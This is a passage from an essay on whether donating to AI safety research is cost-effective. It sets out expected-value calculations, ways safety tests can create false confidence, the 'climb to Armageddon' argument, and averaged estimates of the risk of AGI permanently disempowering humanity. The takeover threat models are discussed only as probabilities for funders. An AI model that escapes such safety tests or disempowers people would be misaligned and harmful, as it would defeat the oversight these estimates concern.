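If a career in the field costs $1.8 million and has a 1 in 2 million chance of being decisive, a $1,000 donation has about a 1 in 3.6 billion chance. Nobody can judge a probability that small directly. But voters can work out their tiny chance of deciding an election from the number of other voters and how close the race is. A donor can similarly work out her chance from an estimate of what the whole field achieves, if she has good reasons for that estimate and her money buys more of the same kind of work. If her charity is trying something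 no one else is doing, or the field can't use more money, the field's overall chance of success is a poor guide to hers.

She may not need to count future generations to justify the donation either. A 1 in 3.6 billion chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive amounts to about 2.2 lives saved in expectation, or one for every $450 donated. Effective altruists often estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. This comparison addresses the charge of Pascal's mugging but not Karnofsky's objection, because the nets would be the better choice if her estimate were ten times too high.

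### Safety work that adds to the danger

All these calculations assume that safety work either helps or does nothing. A calculation in powers of ten can't represent harm, because every power of ten is positive.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of removing one percentage point of risk, a 30% chance of adding 1.5 points and a 10% chance of doing nothing. On average, it would remove 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.15 points. An analyst who considered only the good outcome would expect 0.6 points, four times as much. If the 10% chance of doing nothing were instead a chance of adding 1.5 points, the expected benefit would be zero.

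Safety work can do harm by speeding up AI development. McAleese guessed that an extra month of safety research lowers the risk by about 0.08 points. By that estimate, a training method that removes 0.05 points would still be harmful if it made AI products so much more useful that superintelligence arrived a month sooner. Defenders of such work often reply that companies would have discovered a profitable method anyway, but in that case the work also did little for safety.

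A safety test can also increase risk by creating false confidence. In a hypothetical case, a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its developer has no reliable way to check. The developer therefore restricts its use, so a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe only 5% of the time, and the overall risk is 0.5%. Researchers then invent a test that catches 70% of dangerous systems. The developer trusts the test and widely releases any system that passes. A dangerous system on wide release would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, so the overall risk rises to at least 0.9%.

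| | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No test, restricted use | 0.5% |
| Test, wide release | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9% |
| Test, restricted use | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.15% |

The value of a technical tool can depend on what a company's managers do with it. The test nearly doubles the risk if the developer loosens its restrictions and releases widely, but cuts the risk by more than two-thirds if the developer keeps them. To make wide release as safe as the original restrictions, the test would have to catch 83% of dangerous systems.

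A project that might do harm can still be worth funding, as the one with the 60% chance of success is at 0.15 points. A funder can estimate the chance of harm separately from the size of the effect, and look for projects that are less likely to speed up AI or encourage careless releases.

### The argument that safety makes the fall worse

Two of the three philosophers who wrote about the four survival stories have also argued that safety work in general might be harmful. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. If a friend hands it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

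Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
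4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't take these safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't oppose measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. The paper gives three reasons for doubt. First, every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment. Second, safety requires precision, which gets harder as the target shrinks, while almost any use of great power can do damage. Third, even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes exceed safety, and the later this happens, the worse the result.

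These reasons make failure more likely but not certain. If safety work improves quickly enough, the total chance of failure can level off well below 100%, as the same two philosophers' survival stories allow. But the argument doesn't depend on failure being certain. If a late failure would be ten times as bad as an early one, delaying the first failure is harmful unless it also reduces the chance of failure to below one in ten.

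One reply to the second premise is that people can limit the damage. A net under the climber would make a high fall survivable, and handles fixed to the rock would help her climb and give her something to grab as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles might be a good idea, but they doubt that people could limit the damage from a very powerful AI, because the same fallible people and institutions would have to do it and some harm, including death, is irreversible.

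The most serious weakness is that the argument counts only the first failure. The paper itself considers a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though the first successful attack is then on the town, which is worse. Similarly, withholding AI safety measures helps only if a small early disaster makes a large later one less likely.

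Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill a billion. With safety measures, there is no early failure and a 50% chance of the late one, so the expected loss is 500 million lives. Without them, the early failure is certain. If it frightens people into reforms that lower the chance of the late failure to 45%, the expected loss falls to about 450 million, and the safety measures were a mistake. If people carry on as before, the chance stays at 50%, and withholding the measures adds 10,000 deaths.

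Cappelen and his co-authors call it "somewhat naive" to hope that one failure would end all further climbing, though they admit they can't refute it. Their doubt also weakens their own argument, which depends on early failures changing what people do. They reply that if the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself, the choice is no longer simple. They also suggest that apparently safe AI would attract more investment and so bring the worst disaster closer. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how people respond to accidents and to success, which will differ between, for example, a better alarm that makes developers stop and a patch that lets them carry on.

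### What averaging hides

An average can mislead even when every input is reasonable. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a philanthropic fund's contest, collected estimates from 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. Each person estimated the probability of each step in a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, assuming AGI had been invented and the earlier steps had happened.

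| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 57.0% |
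| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay then ran a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the results.

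Many results are low because one small probability lowers the whole product and no large one can make up for it. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the risk falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

The simulation shows that an average of 18.7% is compatible with a world that is probably quite safe, but not that the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. If two worlds are equally likely, and the risk is 40% in one and 0.1% in the other, the chance of catastrophe is about 20%, but the geometric mean is 2%. Someone who sold insurance priced at 2% should expect to lose money. The essay concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and says the distribution matters more than any single figure.

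Each simulated world combines answers from different people, so the distribution leaves out any tendency for people who think alignment is hard to think containment is hard too. Accounting for that tendency would produce more very dangerous worlds and more very safe ones, and would raise the average. Also, half the simulated worlds are safe partly because some respondents gave low answers, which are evidence of disagreement, not of how often safe worlds occur.

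Uncertainty about the risk also doesn't indicate how much of it people can remove. In the two-world example, suppose safety work would remove a quarter of the risk in the dangerous world and none in the safe one. Its expected benefit is half of 10 points, or 5 points. Now suppose the same work would remove none of the risk in the dangerous world and half of it in the safe one. The expected benefit is then half of 0.05 points, or 0.025 points, which is 200 times smaller, although the distribution of risk is the same.

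The essay nevertheless predicts that most safety projects that were cost-effective before its analysis will still be so, because the field is young and good opportunities probably remain. That may be true, but it is a separate assumption about tractability that doesn't follow from the simulation. The essay also recommends spending more to find out whether we live in a dangerous world. That would be valuable if safety work could remove a quarter of the risk in a dangerous world, because a funder could then spend heavily if the world is dangerous and save the money if it isn't. If safety research couldn't help in a dangerous world, the discovery would be useful mainly as an argument for not building AGI.

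### Whether ambitious people overrate their chances

An effective altruist who edits AI safety research has argued that his community is biased towards believing problems are solvable. After he failed a work trial at a prominent organisation, he learned that someone there had called him "a bit of a downer", though colleagues elsewhere found him unusually cheerful. He suggests the difference arises because talented people with good jobs to fall back on can risk attempting long shots, and ambitious organisations hire and reward those who treat every obstacle as a challenge. He thinks this attitude is useful for people doing the work but unreliable for a donor deciding whether to fund it.

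To test the case for AI safety, he assumed a 6% chance that AI kills everyone. He also assumed a 10% chance that people would identify measures that could cut that risk by a tenth, and a 10% chance that they would carry out those measures successfully. The expected benefit is 8 billion × 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 480,000 lives. Saving as many people with malaria nets would cost $1.92 billion at $4,000 a life. He considered even these chances too optimistic, and decided to give his own money to malaria nets.

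In an earlier version, he assumed that the measures would remove only a hundredth of the risk, for an expected reduction of 1 part in 10,000. He also made an arithmetic mistake that overstated the number of lives saved by a factor of 100. When a commenter pointed out the mistake, he corrected it and raised the share of the risk removed from a hundredth to a tenth. He said that an expected reduction of 1 in 10,000 felt about right to him, but that 1 in 1,000 felt about as plausible. With the lower figure, the benefit is 48,000 lives, and saving that many people with nets would cost $192 million. That is more than a year and a half of philanthropic funding for AI safety at the 2024 rate, so even his pessimistic figure could justify some spending.

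The commenter who found the mistake thought the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe was closer to 1 in 10. He objected to breaking a claim into steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability, because the result depends on how many steps the author chooses. For example, splitting "carry them out successfully" into two stages, each with a 10% chance, would have made the estimated benefit ten times smaller.

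He also questioned the combination of a 94% chance that all will be well anyway and near-certainty that nobody can help otherwise, which implies that the problem is almost certainly either trivial or almost impossible. The commenter asked how anyone could be so sure that 1,000 researchers couldn't solve it in ten years. Under the wide range of difficulty used to illustrate Cotton-Barratt's method, that much work had a 25% chance of success. The author answers, in effect, that optimism is what leads people to believe the difficulty lies just within reach. But a forecaster who spreads her probability widely doesn't need to believe that it does, only that it might.

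Another commenter thought the author had set the standard for success too high, because developers might avoid the worst accidents without making an AI pursue a goal exactly as they intended, and a few governments might be enough to enforce useful rules. The author partly agreed, saying he had combined the strict requirements of people like Yudkowsky with the much lower risk estimates of moderates. Someone who accepts those requirements would normally put the risk far above 6%.

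Others doubted that the bias exists in the form he described. One said many of the most ambitious effective altruists are quite pessimistic. Another had found that people at ordinary technology companies were more confident in their organisations than effective altruists were in theirs. A rejected job applicant's experience is weak evidence about a whole community. Still, some bias would be unsurprising among people who have chosen to work on AI safety.

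Such a bias matters less when the estimate is rougher. If enthusiasts typically overestimate by a factor of ten, the analyst's 10,000 should be cut to 1,000 before it is adjusted. This correction lowers the adjusted figure from 6 times the typical project to 4 if the error spread is 2, and from 1,600 times to 250 if the spread is 0.5.
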